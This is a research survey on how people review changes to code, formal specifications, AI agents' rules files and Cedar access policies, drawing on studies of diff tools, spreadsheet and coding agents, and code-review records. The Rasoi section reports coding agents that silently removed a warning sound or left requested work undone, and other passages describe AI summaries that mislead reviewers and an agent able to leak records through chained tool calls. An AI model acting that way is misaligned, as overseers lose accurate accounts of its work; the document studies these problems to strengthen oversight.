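Some tools keep the familiar layout of a text diff and make it more precise. Spike, for example, highlights changes within a line in the programmer's editor. There is data on what readers think of the output of *BDiff*, the text-based tool that recognises moved and copied blocks.

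Its developers asked five software engineers and five graduate students to rate diffs of 300 real changes to Python, Java and XML files. Half of the changes included a moved or copied block. Each change went to two people, who saw the programmer's description of it and scored the output of six tools from 1 to 6.

| Tool | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BDiff | Compares lines and blocks | 5.73 |
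| ldiff | Compares lines, and recognises edited and moved ones | 5.04 |
| Git | Compares lines | 4.61 |
| GPT-5-mini | AI model | 4.13 |
| GumTree | Compares syntax trees | 4.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | AI model | 1.53 |

The raters gave opinions about quality and didn't have to find errors. People can prefer a display that doesn't help them, as happened with the English versions of temporal logic formulas. The raters named the tools in their comments, so they may also have known which diffs came from the researchers' own tool.

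GumTree's low score is surprising, because in earlier research people often found its output easier to understand than a text diff. BDiff's developers suggest that the earlier test used simpler changes and raters who knew more about syntax trees. Three of the five software engineers in the new test found GumTree's output hard to follow. The layout may also have lowered its score, because GumTree's diffs appeared in its own web display, while the researchers converted most of the others to a style that matched BDiff's. One rater complained that GumTree's display didn't line up the old and new code.

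GumTree also reported no difference for 128 of the roughly 3,000 changes in the full collection, because it ignores formatting. The researchers told raters to give the lowest score whenever a tool failed to analyse a change. If these cases counted as failures, GumTree lost points for an answer that a specification reviewer would consider right. But they are only about 4% of the collection, so they can explain only part of the gap.

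Raters didn't always like the extra information. BDiff scored 5.81 on changes without moved or copied blocks and 5.65 on those with them. One rater complained that some diffs showed too many moves and copies. Three said that overlapping edits made a diff chaotic and that Git's plainer version was easier to understand. A tool for specifications might therefore work better if it reported a moved block only when this helps the reviewer, for example by giving a short list of what changed inside the block.

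### Showing the formula behind a change

In a spreadsheet, a new formula may fill a whole column and alter hundreds of values. Highlighting every altered cell shows where the effects are but not their cause. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first tested this kind of highlighting with eight people. Four said it hid the logic of the calculation, and clicking through a large range of cells to check each formula was impractical.

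The researchers then built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that pauses after each meaningful step. It shows the formula it applied, the cells the formula reads, the cells it fills and a short explanation. Users can ask questions, correct one step, or try an alternative and compare the results.

Sixteen people each completed one task with PISTA and one with a basic version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. The tasks involved looking up prices, calculating revenue and removing duplicates.

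| Average per session | PISTA | Basic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in the user's explanation of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The difference in explanations is statistically significant, so people probably understood more of what the agent had done. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the number of problems detected, and that number includes problems the tool itself pointed out. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good.

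Any of these results are also hard to attribute to the formula display, because PISTA differed from the basic agent in seven features and only six of the 16 participants used the display, while 15 explored alternatives. A fairer test would give both groups the same agent and vary only what it highlights.

One participant said that trusting PISTA more meant checking its work less thoroughly. That would be risky for a safety reviewer, because participants met only about half of the requirements with either agent.

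One edit to a definition in a specification can affect many rules, much as one edit to a spreadsheet formula can affect many cells. A display for edit 4 would have to list those rules as well as the changed distance, because a reviewer who sees only "2 m → 1 m" may not know how many rules the change affects.

### Drawing the structure of a change

A diff can also show a large change as a map. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that draws the main parts of a program and the connections between them, then marks what an AI coding agent added, modified or removed. Users can start with the whole system and zoom in on individual components.

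Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust, and noticed a "−1" in the summary of changes. The agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to divide a program into modules, but the map showed no new modules, and the code was broken when the developer ran it. A third found that an agent had not updated some evaluation scripts, which explained why the results had hardly improved.

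These cases show that a map can help developers notice missing or unwanted changes they had overlooked. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody planted errors or searched the projects for what the developers had missed. There was no comparison group either, so some of the developers might have caught the same problems with an ordinary diff.

In the closing survey, 10 of the 12 participants agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding of the program, but only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues see this as a good sign for oversight. However, confidence is weak evidence of understanding, since the people who judged capture-the-flag specifications were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

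A count of removed items would be easy to add to a specification diff, and "1 guarantee removed" is hard to overlook. A map would help less with edit 4, which leaves every part and every connection in place and changes only a number. Two of Rasoi's users ran into a similar limit, which adding more boxes to the map would have done little to fix. One needed to see how changing one part of a physics simulation would affect later calculations, and the other needed to know exactly which functions still used an old database.

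### Which examples to show

A semantic diff can show a reviewer a witness, which is a case that two versions of a specification treat differently, but there are usually many to choose from. The closest experiments tested examples from Alloy, whose software searches for cases that fit a specification. Each example came from a single specification, so none showed a difference between two versions.

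In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested whether the smallest example is the clearest. About 60 students on a university logic course had written a specification of a method for freeing computer memory. The method counts the references to each memory cell and frees the cell when its count reaches zero. It fails when cells refer to each other in a loop, because their counts never reach zero. The students looked at examples of this failure and had to write a rule that excluded all such loops. One group saw the smallest possible examples, and the other saw the largest that fitted within a size limit.

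| | Smallest examples | Largest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Students who started | 35 | 25 |
| Gave up and went back to Alloy's usual examples | 28 | 10 |
| Excluded every loop | 3 | 2 |
| Excluded only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed an unrelated rule | 1 | 8 |

The smallest loop is a single cell that refers to itself, so a student who saw mainly such loops could easily conclude that self-reference was the only problem. The largest examples contained longer loops, but self-references stood out in the drawings. Danas and colleagues didn't measure how students did when they saw only Alloy's usual examples, so the results can't show that either the smallest or the largest examples are worse than arbitrary ones. An earlier thesis on the same question, *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, reported that minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did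 harm in others.

The students saw only accurate examples, but many drew too narrow a conclusion from them. This is a reason to be cautious about Maoz and colleagues' suggestion that a tool should show the smallest witness in each group.

Danas and colleagues also tested two ways to explain a result. In their example, a specification for a cats' club wrongly kept out a cat called Kitty Bacon. The broad display highlighted a set of conditions that together meant he could never join. The narrow display highlighted only the conditions that kept him out in the example on the screen.

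Of the 28 students who saw the broad display, 22 chose the right repair, and none chose the repair that would have damaged another definition. Of the 35 who saw the narrow display, 23 chose the right repair and six chose the damaging one. Danas and colleagues suspect that the extra highlighting made students think about the rest of the specification.

A test on paid online workers had the opposite result. The workers read two simpler specifications in English and had to name the rule that excluded a given case. The results below cover the 192 workers who had shown in training that they understood the task.

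| Specification | Right answer with the broad display | Right answer with the narrow display |
|---|---|---|
| Address book | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Grade book | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

The results may disagree because the two tasks differed. The workers only had to find a cause, and fewer highlights gave them fewer wrong answers to choose from. The students had to choose a repair, so they had to consider its side effects. Specification reviewers do both, so a tool could first highlight the edit that produced a witness, then let the reviewer bring up the other rules that depend on the same definition. Highlighting alone won't always lead reviewers to the cause, though. In the address book test, the narrow display marked a single rule, and 46% of the workers still blamed a different one.

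### Examples that break one rule

Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, asked whether people learn more if some of the examples they see are invalid. They recruited 848 people online and kept the results of those whose written answers showed they were paying attention. Participants never saw the specification. They tried to work out its rules from 12 labelled examples, such as drawings of who cooks at a family dinner, and then judged whether eight new examples were valid.

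To produce an invalid example for a given rule, the researchers had Alloy search for a case in which

that rule is false, and all the other rules are true

Each such case is a near miss, meaning it breaks exactly one rule. A case that broke several would not show which rule mattered. In the comparison below, one group saw 12 valid examples, and the other saw eight valid examples and four near misses. Both groups saw them one at a time.

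| Hidden rules | Valid examples only | With near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| Feeding ritual | 69% | 77% |
| Space travel | 72% | 76% |

The percentages are average scores on the first test, where guessing would give 50%. Only the improvement for the family dinner is statistically significant, but the other two differences are in the same direction. Showing three or six valid examples at once made no clear difference.

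Some participants also had a button that turned a near miss into a similar valid example, so they could see exactly what was wrong with it. People with the button did worse than the first group on the feeding ritual but had the best results of any group on space travel, the most complicated of the three. The difference on space travel could be due to chance.

A fourth set of rules described a town with homes, workplaces, roads and bike paths. Of the 74 people who started that test, 29 finished and met the researchers' standard, and they scored 45% on average, no better than guessing. This group saw near misses too, so good examples evidently can't make up for too much complexity. Real specifications are far larger than the town's rules, but reviewers, unlike the participants, can read the rules.

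The results suggest that a semantic diff should pair each witness with a similar case that both versions forbid. For edit 4, the tool could show a robot passing someone at 1 m/s from 1.5 m away, which the edit newly allows, next to a robot passing at the same speed from 0.9 m away, which remains forbidden. The reviewer would see both what changed and where the change stops. In a think-aloud study of six students by Dyer and colleagues, those who saw several examples together assumed that each group illustrated one rule, even when it didn't. Reviewers may likewise look for a connection between unrelated edits if a tool shows their witnesses on the same screen.

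### Summaries written by AI models

An AI model can summarize a change in a few sentences, which are easier to read than any other display but also harder to check. In the spreadsheet study, the basic agent's users had only such a summary to explain its work, and they described what it had done in less detail than PISTA's users did. But PISTA's users also had explanations written by an AI model, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a summary.

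Other signs suggest that summaries leave things out. One of Rasoi's users asked Claude to summarise an unfamiliar program and found that the summary missed key details, while the map gave enough of an overview to start work. Another valued the map as a way to check a change without relying only on the agent's explanation.

In the BDiff ratings, the two AI models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, had to produce an exact list of edits. Raters found missing edits and wrong line numbers, even in simple changes. Current models are far more capable, but there is little reason to ask any model for an exact list when BDiff computes one in about a tenth of a second. A model is more useful for explaining why someone might have made the change.

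A fluent explanation can also stop people from checking. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans from AI agents easily misled users. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI model's answer. People relied less on wrong answers when they used these interfaces, but they preferred less demanding interfaces that led to worse results. A team that chooses its summary tool by asking reviewers which one they like could therefore choose the one that helps least.

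With a formal specification, a tool can check some of the claims in a summary. If an agent describes edit 4 as "reduces unnecessary slowing and leaves behaviour close to people unchanged", a solver can test the second half once someone has defined "close". The tool could print the result beside the sentence and mark "unnecessary" as a judgement for the reviewer to make.

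## Code review records and surveys

Code review tools record years of ordinary work, whereas experimenters usually watch people review a prepared change for about an hour. The records include who reviewed each change, where they commented and what happened to the code afterwards. Researchers have searched these records for signs of missed defects and asked reviewers what they find hard. Nearly all of this research concerns program code, but one recent study covers written rules for AI agents, which are closer to a specification.

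### Later bug fixes as a sign of missed defects

In the experiment on file position, people were less likely to find one of the two planted errors when its file came last. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for a similar pattern in 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects.

Nobody has a list of the defects that reviewers missed in these projects, so the researchers inferred them from later changes. If a pull request changed a file, and the next pull request to change that file did so in a bug-fixing commit, they assumed that the first review had missed a defect. They treated a commit as bug-fixing if its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix", "error" or "crash".

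By this measure, reviewers had missed a defect in 56.7% of the files at the top of the list and 61.5% of those in 30th place. These percentages cover only files that a later pull request changed, so they don't mean that more than half of all reviewed files had defects.

A later fix is only a rough sign that a reviewer missed a defect. The bug may be older than the change under review, or the fix may respond to a requirement that came later. Two evaluators checked 384 commits by hand, and each agreed with at least 96% of the labels. They judged only whether the commits fixed bugs, so their agreement doesn't show that an earlier reviewer could have caught those bugs.

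The correlation with position is also very weak (0.022), and it doesn't prove that position caused anything. Files late in the alphabet may differ from early ones in how complicated they are or how often people change them, and the researchers didn't control for either. The comparison is also partly between large and small pull requests, since every pull request has a first file but only those with at least 30 files have a 30th. The experiment is much better evidence that position matters.

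The rate of later fixes also varied with the size of the pull request. It was above 60% for two or three files, 35.1% for ten, and above 59% for more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them, but they warn against treating ten files as an ideal. Such a steep drop at one size is hard to explain by reviewers' attention alone, so it needs confirming on other data.

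In the results on comments, each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that any particular file received a comment by about 8.7%. These cuts multiply, so ten more files reduce the odds to about 40% of what they were. A specification edit is therefore less likely to receive a comment in a pull request with many files than in one with few.

A comment on a file doesn't show that the file is safe. In pull requests of the same size, files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of receiving a comment than other files. This may be because complicated files get more comments and have more bugs. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, describes earlier studies in which files that later had defects often received less rigorous review, so the evidence is mixed.

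### What developers think of file order

Rahman, Codabux and Roy had earlier surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet*. Of the 1,069 who rated alphabetical order, 10.2% thought it was the best order for reviewing, 53.9% thought it wasn't, and the rest were neutral. People who followed the order liked it no better than people who didn't. Those who defended it mostly said it was predictable, or good enough for a small change.

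About 42% of reviewers said they follow the alphabetical file list. Others start with the most important files or group related files together. About 41% rearrange files in their heads or with other tools when they dislike the order. One reviewer said they kept in mind the next three to six files they planned to review.

The survey is weaker evidence that the order makes people miss bugs. Only about 8% of respondents said file order had ever affected their ability to find bugs, while more than half said "maybe". Even a firm answer would be hard to interpret, since most participants in the file-position experiment didn't notice the effect on their own reviews.

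People are probably better at judging what they find difficult. The most common complaint, made in 836 of 2,093 responses, was that it is hard to understand how a change affects other files. Another 439 were about keeping track of dependencies between files. For a specification, a list of the rules that depend on an edited definition would address both complaints more directly than a new file order.

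### What reviewers find

Most programmers say that code review is for finding defects. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites a survey at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, in which 165 managers and 873 programmers gave this as their main reason for code review.

According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft that most review comments concerned style, minor improvements and questions about what the author intended. Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, went further, concluding that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and are mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. *The End of Code Review* argues that AI agents should replace human inspection, so it has a reason to stress these findings.

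Counts from other projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study of over 1,400 changes that programmers made in response to reviews in two open-source projects. About 75% of the changes made the code easier to maintain, and 25% corrected what it did. *Does Order Matter?* cites a similar figure of 75% from a 2001 study by Siy and Votta. Security comes up in only about 1% of comments, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review*. This fits the experiment in which few people noticed security flaws until someone told them to look.

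These proportions suggest what reviewers are used to doing. A reviewer can often propose a better name from the diff alone, whereas finding a functional error usually means working out how the program behaves. Someone who brings the same habits to a specification may improve its wording and still approve a bad limit. The proportions don't show how many functional errors reviewers miss, because if most of the problems in a change are bad names and duplicated code, even a perfect reviewer will write mostly about those.

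Review also has benefits that defect counts don't measure. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites field studies in which review spread knowledge and kept colleagues aware of each other's work. People who review a specification need that knowledge too, because they can't judge the next edit well if they have lost track of what the current version says. A tool that hides most edits could save them time but leave them knowing less about the specification.

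### Reviews of refactorings

Refactorings took longer to review than other changes in both settings that AlOmar and her colleagues studied, even though a refactoring shouldn't change what a program does.

*Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (AlOmar, AlRubaye and colleagues, 2021) compared 161 reviews of refactorings at Xerox with 161 reviews of other changes, all from 2019. The two groups were matched by author and by the part of the printer software that the change affected. Refactorings led to longer discussions than other changes.

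*Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen, 2022) compared 5,505 reviews of refactoring changes with 5,505 reviews of other changes in OpenStack, a large collection of open-source software for cloud computing. The median refactoring review lasted a little over twice as long as the median for other reviews. The table gives some other medians.

| Median per review | Refactorings | Other changes |
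|---|---|---|
| Comments | 9 | 6 |
| Revisions | 3 | 2 |
| Files changed | 3 | 1 |
| Lines added or deleted | 114 | 11 |

The refactorings were about ten times as large, which could easily explain the extra time. The researchers selected changes with the word "refactor" in both the title and the description, so they probably included big, deliberate reorganisations and missed small renames made alongside other work. The Xerox comparison didn't match changes by size either. Neither study shows that a refactoring is harder to review than another change of the same size.

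Time is also a poor measure of difficulty. When the OpenStack researchers read 384 of the longest reviews, they found some in which a reviewer approved the change and then nobody did anything for days or months. In others, reviewers asked the author to separate the refactoring from other edits, or to add tests first to make them more confident that nothing would break.

At Xerox, 24 developers also answered a survey about what they find hard when they review refactorings:

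- 17 worried that the change would break something that worked.
- 14 had to investigate its effect on the quality of the software.
- 11 mentioned poor documentation.
- 10 had trouble understanding why the author wanted the change.

A proof that the two versions of a formal specification are equivalent would settle the first worry but not the last two. The reviewer would still need to know why someone wanted to reorganise it. AlOmar and colleagues recommended that authors at Xerox describe the intent of each refactoring, how they did it and what effect it has. An editor could do the same for a specification in a few sentences.

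### More code and fewer comments per line

AI tools have increased the amount of code that people have to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) tracked 337 regular contributors to 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. From the first quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code they each submitted per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

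People still review most changes, but they write fewer comments relative to the amount of code. The table leaves out 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk. The last two rows are the study's monthly totals divided by the number of pull requests that people reviewed.

| | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
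| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For pull requests with no detected AI use, comments per thousand lines fell by 54%, mostly because the changes got larger. The average pull request that people reviewed was about 65% longer than in early 2024 and received about a quarter fewer comments. So reviewers still give each change some attention, but they seem to give each line less.

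That is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement, because a reviewer can read a change closely without commenting. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody would expect reviewers to discuss. AI reviewers may now point out simple problems before a person looks. The "no AI use detected" group also contains some AI-written code, because the researchers could identify it only from traces such as a tool's name in the commit.

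The bulk accounts, which each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, are a clearer cause for concern. Their combined share of all merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15%. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In the repositories that were active throughout, the June figure was higher, at 44%.

Other records suggest that people have become more careful with AI-written code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by humans. This is compatible with the fall in comments, since people can review more changes while saying less about each.

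For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had asked for the work examined it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. A safety project would have to make the same decision about a person who asks an agent to revise a specification and then approves the result. That person knows what the edit is for, but may also be keen to make a failed proof pass.

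### Written rules for AI agents

Programmers often use files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to give coding agents standing instructions, like which commands to run or which files never to touch. Like a safety specification, these files are short texts that govern what an AI system does, so a one-line edit can have wide effects. But they are written in ordinary prose, so no solver can compare two versions.

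*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. In about 72% of them, no human or AI reviewer raised a concern about the instructions. The share among all such pull requests may well be higher, because the study included only those with at least one comment from someone other than the pull request's author.

In 69% of the pull requests, the author changed the instructions along with other files, most often code. In 949 of the 2,870, reviewers commented on something else and never mentioned the instructions. A project could prevent this by requiring a separate pull request for every specification edit, or by blocking a merge until someone has approved the specification file.

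When people did comment on the instructions, they paid more attention to substance than the studies of ordinary code would suggest. Missing content came up in 24.6% of their comments, and spelling or layout in only 2.8%. Some asked whether a rule should exist at all. One reviewer objected to a setting that let Claude run any "cat" command, which prints a file's contents, because Claude might read a file of passwords and send them to the model.

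AI reviewers focused more on formatting, which came up in 19% of their comments. Yang and colleagues also gave three AI review tools the full repositories and checked how many of 1,912 human concerns the tools raised. The best tool raised 3.9% of them. The scoring gave no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised, and the models behind the tools, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest. A project should still test a newer model on its own past edits before letting it replace a human reviewer.

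### Why a specification's records need different measures

Measures that work for code can be useless for a specification, which is shorter and has more meaning in each line. In the warehouse example, edit 4 replaces one digit. If one reviewer comments on that line, the rate is 1,000 comments per thousand changed lines, and if nobody does, it is zero. Neither rate is a good measure of how carefully anyone thought about the new distance. The time between opening the diff and approving it might be more informative, although the reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else.

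Later fixes would be an even less reliable sign of missed errors in specifications than in code. A bug in a program often causes a crash or a wrong answer, and someone fixes it. People also notice when a specification is too strict, because it blocks systems they want to use. But a specification that is too weak makes proofs easier to find, so everything may appear to work until a robot hits someone. Counting later fixes would therefore reveal many of the overly strict edits but few of the dangerously weak ones.

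One advantage of formal specifications is that a researcher could run a semantic diff on every edit in a project's history and list those that weakened the specification or added an assumption to the world model. The researcher could then check the review records to see how many of these edits anyone had commented on. Many would be deliberate, so the list wouldn't be a count of mistakes, but experts could re-examine the edits that drew no comments and find out how many were intended.

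## Change checks in use for access policies and formal libraries

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses semantic checks on access policies every day. As with Margrave, these policies give yes-or-no answers, which makes them well suited to semantic diffing. Each answer depends only on the request and stored facts about the people and files involved, so a witness is a single request, such as Alice trying to view a certain photo, which a reviewer can judge without reading any logic.

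### Comparing two versions of a Cedar policy

AWS designed the Cedar policy language with this kind of analysis in mind. Each policy permits or forbids some requests. Cedar allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

*Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes free tools that AWS released in 2025 for checking Cedar access policies. One tool translates two sets of policies into formulas and uses a solver to compare them. It reports one of the four outcomes of a semantic diff, labelled "Equivalent", "More Permissive" (weaker), "Less Permissive" (stronger) and "Incomparable".

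The announcement works through an edit to a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets a user view or comment on a photo if this is true:

owner or (image and not private)

Here "owner" means that the user owns the photo, and "image" means that the file name ends in .png or .jpg. To make the policy easier to read, an editor splits it into three. The first permits owners, the second permits everyone to see image files, and the third forbids access to private files. Since a "forbid" overrides every "permit", the new version allows a request if this is true:

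(owner or image) and not private

The solver first looks for a request that only the new version allows. In such a request, the photo can't be private, and either the user owns it or it is an image. The old version allows both cases, so no such request exists.

It then looks for a request that only the old version allows. If the photo isn't private, the two versions agree, so the photo must be private. The old version let only the owner see a private photo, so the witness is a request by Alice to view a private photo of her own.

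The tool reports that the edit is "Less Permissive" for both viewing and commenting. A reviewer checking only for leaks might have approved it, since nobody gains access, and every user would then have lost access to their private photos. AWS corrects the edit by attaching the exception for private files only to the second policy, and the tool reports that the result is equivalent to the original.

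The output printed in the announcement gives a verdict for each combination of user type, action and resource type, but no witness. A reviewer would learn that viewing had become stricter but would have to work out which users were affected. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) shows, with a to-do list application, that the underlying method can also produce a witness. Any user may create lists and view the lists they own, but a separate policy forbids interns from creating lists. An editor merges the ban into the first policy and accidentally applies it to viewing as well. The witness is a user called Aaron who can no longer view his own lists, together with the stored fact that he is an intern.

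Cedar Analysis can also check a single set of policies for parts that have no effect. For example, it reports a "permit" whose conditions contradict each other. This is much like a vacuity check.

### What SymCert proves about the comparison

If the comparison tool had a bug, it could report "Equivalent" for a consequential edit, and the reviewer would have no reason to look further. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes how AWS guards against this. SymCert is a framework, written in Lean, for building policy analyses and proving two things about each one:

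- **Soundness.** If the analysis reports that no request breaks a property, then none does.
- **Completeness.** If the analysis returns a witness, the witness is a possible case that really does break the property.

Completeness is harder to prove because a solver's answer may include impossible facts. In Torlak's example, a policy for an online learning site lets users take introductory computer science courses. The solver finds a course that a user may take, but its answer also makes the category "All" a member of itself. SymCert keeps the solver's answer for everything the policies can refer to and removes all group memberships from the rest. Torlak proves that this repair doesn't change how the policies behave, so the reviewer sees an example that could occur.

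The proofs assume that the solver and the 566 lines of code connecting SymCert to it are correct. They cover only the version written in Lean, not the Rust rewrite that AWS uses in its production service. AWS tests the two versions against each other every day on random inputs.

This assurance took a lot of work. SymCert's roughly 2,200 lines of program and 21,700 lines of proof took 663 hours. With the framework in place, writing and proving five analyses took one working day. When dates and times were added to the Cedar language, a developer new to Lean spent eight days extending SymCert. A project with its own specification language would have to plan for similar work whenever the language grows. But the proofs did catch subtle bugs in the translation into formulas, which Torlak says are hard to find by testing alone.

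### How much people use these checks

An older AWS tool, Zelkova, analyses policies in the language that controls access to AWS's own services. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) reported that AWS ran Zelkova many millions of times a day and that it answered 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds. It was this fast even though wildcards in policies make the problem extremely hard in the worst case.

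Newer figures for Zelkova's scale are less exact than they look. Torlak writes that AWS invokes Zelkova a billion times a day, but that number comes from a 2022 paper. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* also gives about a billion a day, but it counts calls to the solver cvc5 from several Amazon products. Zelkova is still in use. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that a service that finds data outsiders can reach relies on Zelkova, and that its findings can take up to 30 minutes to update after a policy edit.

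The more recent speed figures are for Cedar. Cutler and colleagues measured an average of 75 milliseconds to translate and solve a question. On eight example applications, Torlak found median times of under 20 milliseconds to generate a question and under 40 to solve it. At these speeds, a project could check every edit without making anyone wait.

Zelkova checks whether one policy is at most as permissive as another. An administrator can therefore write a limit once, as a policy, and have the tool compare every later version with it. In an example by Backes and colleagues, the first policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Under the second policy, anyone on the internet can read the class roster, and anyone not listed as a student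 can read the answers. A quick reader may miss this because the exception for students looks reassuring. Zelkova confirms that the first policy is at most as permissive as the second, and the reverse check fails.

Use at this scale is good evidence that the method is fast and dependable enough for real work, but none of these figures show that reviewers catch more bad edits. A billion calls a day amounts to fewer than a billion reviewed edits, because Access Analyzer sends Zelkova many increasingly specific queries about the same policy, and much of this happens with nobody watching. When AWS announced a related feature, it said that security teams had previously relied on manual reviews or pattern matching, but it didn't say how many errors those methods missed.

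The closest thing to evidence about missed errors comes from the eight example applications that Cedar's own developers published. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on them and found possible mistakes in three. All were policies that were redundant or had no effect because of another policy. People who knew the language well had overlooked these problems, but the problems were fairly harmless, and nobody tested whether a careful reviewer would have spotted them.

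AWS now also applies Cedar to AI agents. According to the documentation for AWS AgentCore, a service for running agents, a gateway checks each tool call against a set of Cedar policies before allowing it. The rules sit outside the language model because, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, "you must treat the LLM as an untrusted actor". These policies are small safety specifications, and comparing two versions could show a reviewer exactly which tool calls an edit newly allows.

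However, the gateway checks each call separately. A policy might reasonably let an agent read customer records and send email, but an agent that does one and then the other could leak the records. To prevent this, the application would have to supply the policy with a history of earlier calls.

### Why Cedar can be compared exactly

Cedar leaves out features that would make exact comparison impossible or unreliable. The table compares some of these restrictions with what a world model is likely to need.

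| Restriction in Cedar | How it helps | What a world model may need |
|---|---|---|
| No general loops or side effects | Each policy becomes one finite formula | Movement over many moments in time |
| Multiplication only by a constant | The solver can always settle the arithmetic | Products of quantities that both vary |
| Every request is allowed or denied | One request is enough for a witness | Limits on the probability of harm |
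| Conditions are short and written by people | The formula stays small | Neural networks with millions of learned numbers |

Cedar also requires a schema, a file that lists an application's types of user, action and resource. The tool can therefore go through a finite list of request types. Within each type, it avoids statements about "every" object, which often make solvers time out. For example, no group may contain itself, but the formula states this only for groups the policies can reach.

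Continuous motion breaks several of these restrictions. A robot's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so the model has to multiply varying quantities. Solvers can handle some formulas like this, though often slowly. If the model describes motion with differential equations, no program can decide in every case whether the robot ever reaches an unsafe state.

If a specification limits the chance of injury to one in ten thousand, a single run in which the robot hits someone doesn't break that limit, so a witness would have to be a whole control program along with its calculated chance of causing an injury. If an editor only raises the limit, the new version is obviously weaker. If the editor lowers the limit but also narrows the definition of "injury", comparing the versions requires calculating probabilities in the world model.

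A neural network in the world model causes a more basic problem. Retraining it can change nearly every number in it, so a text diff is useless. An exact formula for a large network is also far too big for today's solvers.

These difficulties mostly affect the world model, and parts of a specification may still fit a restricted language. The warehouse robot's two rules only compare distance, speed and load with fixed numbers, so someone could write them in Cedar, using centimetres to avoid fractions. Cedar's comparison command would then report Edit 4, which shrinks the slow zone from 2 m to 1 m, as "More Permissive". It would miss Edit 5, which assumes that people stay at least 2 m away. A Cedar schema partly serves as a world model because it defines which requests can occur, but the command takes two sets of policies and only one schema. If an edit changes only the schema, the command compares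 two identical sets of policies.

### Reviewing formal statements in EconCSLib

Mathematicians who use Lean face a different problem. Its language is too expressive for a solver to compare arbitrary statements, and the most important comparison is with an ordinary-language original. EconCSLib, a library of formalised research in economics and computation, illustrates how such reviews work in practice. Garg (2026) reports in *EconCSLib* that AI agents wrote all of the library's nearly one million lines of Lean. The library covers 20 research papers in full and four in part.

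Nobody could read all of that, so the agents put each paper's definitions and theorem statements, without proofs, in a single short file. For one paper on rating systems, this file has 332 lines. A review dashboard shows each statement from the paper beside its Lean version. It also shows a translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, written by an AI model that hasn't seen the paper, and another model's verdict on whether the two match. The reviewer then records a decision.

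The dashboard stores each decision with a hash (a short code like ProofPatch's fingerprints) of the Lean statement. If someone later changes the statement, the dashboard marks the review as "stale".

The dashboard's main weakness is definitions that many papers share. For example, one theorem states that a certain quantity is convex, using a library definition called JensenConvex. A reviewer can confirm that both versions of the theorem use the word "convex" without knowing whether JensenConvex matches the mathematical definition. If the hash covers only the statement, as Garg's description suggests, editing JensenConvex wouldn't make the review stale. ProofPatch avoids this by including the whole dependency closure in its fingerprints.

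The dashboard lists 865 statements from 24 papers, but people have so far reviewed only ten, all from the same paper. Reviewers marked two as uncertain because the statements relied on shared definitions, including JensenConvex, that they could not check. Ten reviews are far too few to measure how well the dashboard works, but they suggest that reviewers will often have this problem with definitions.

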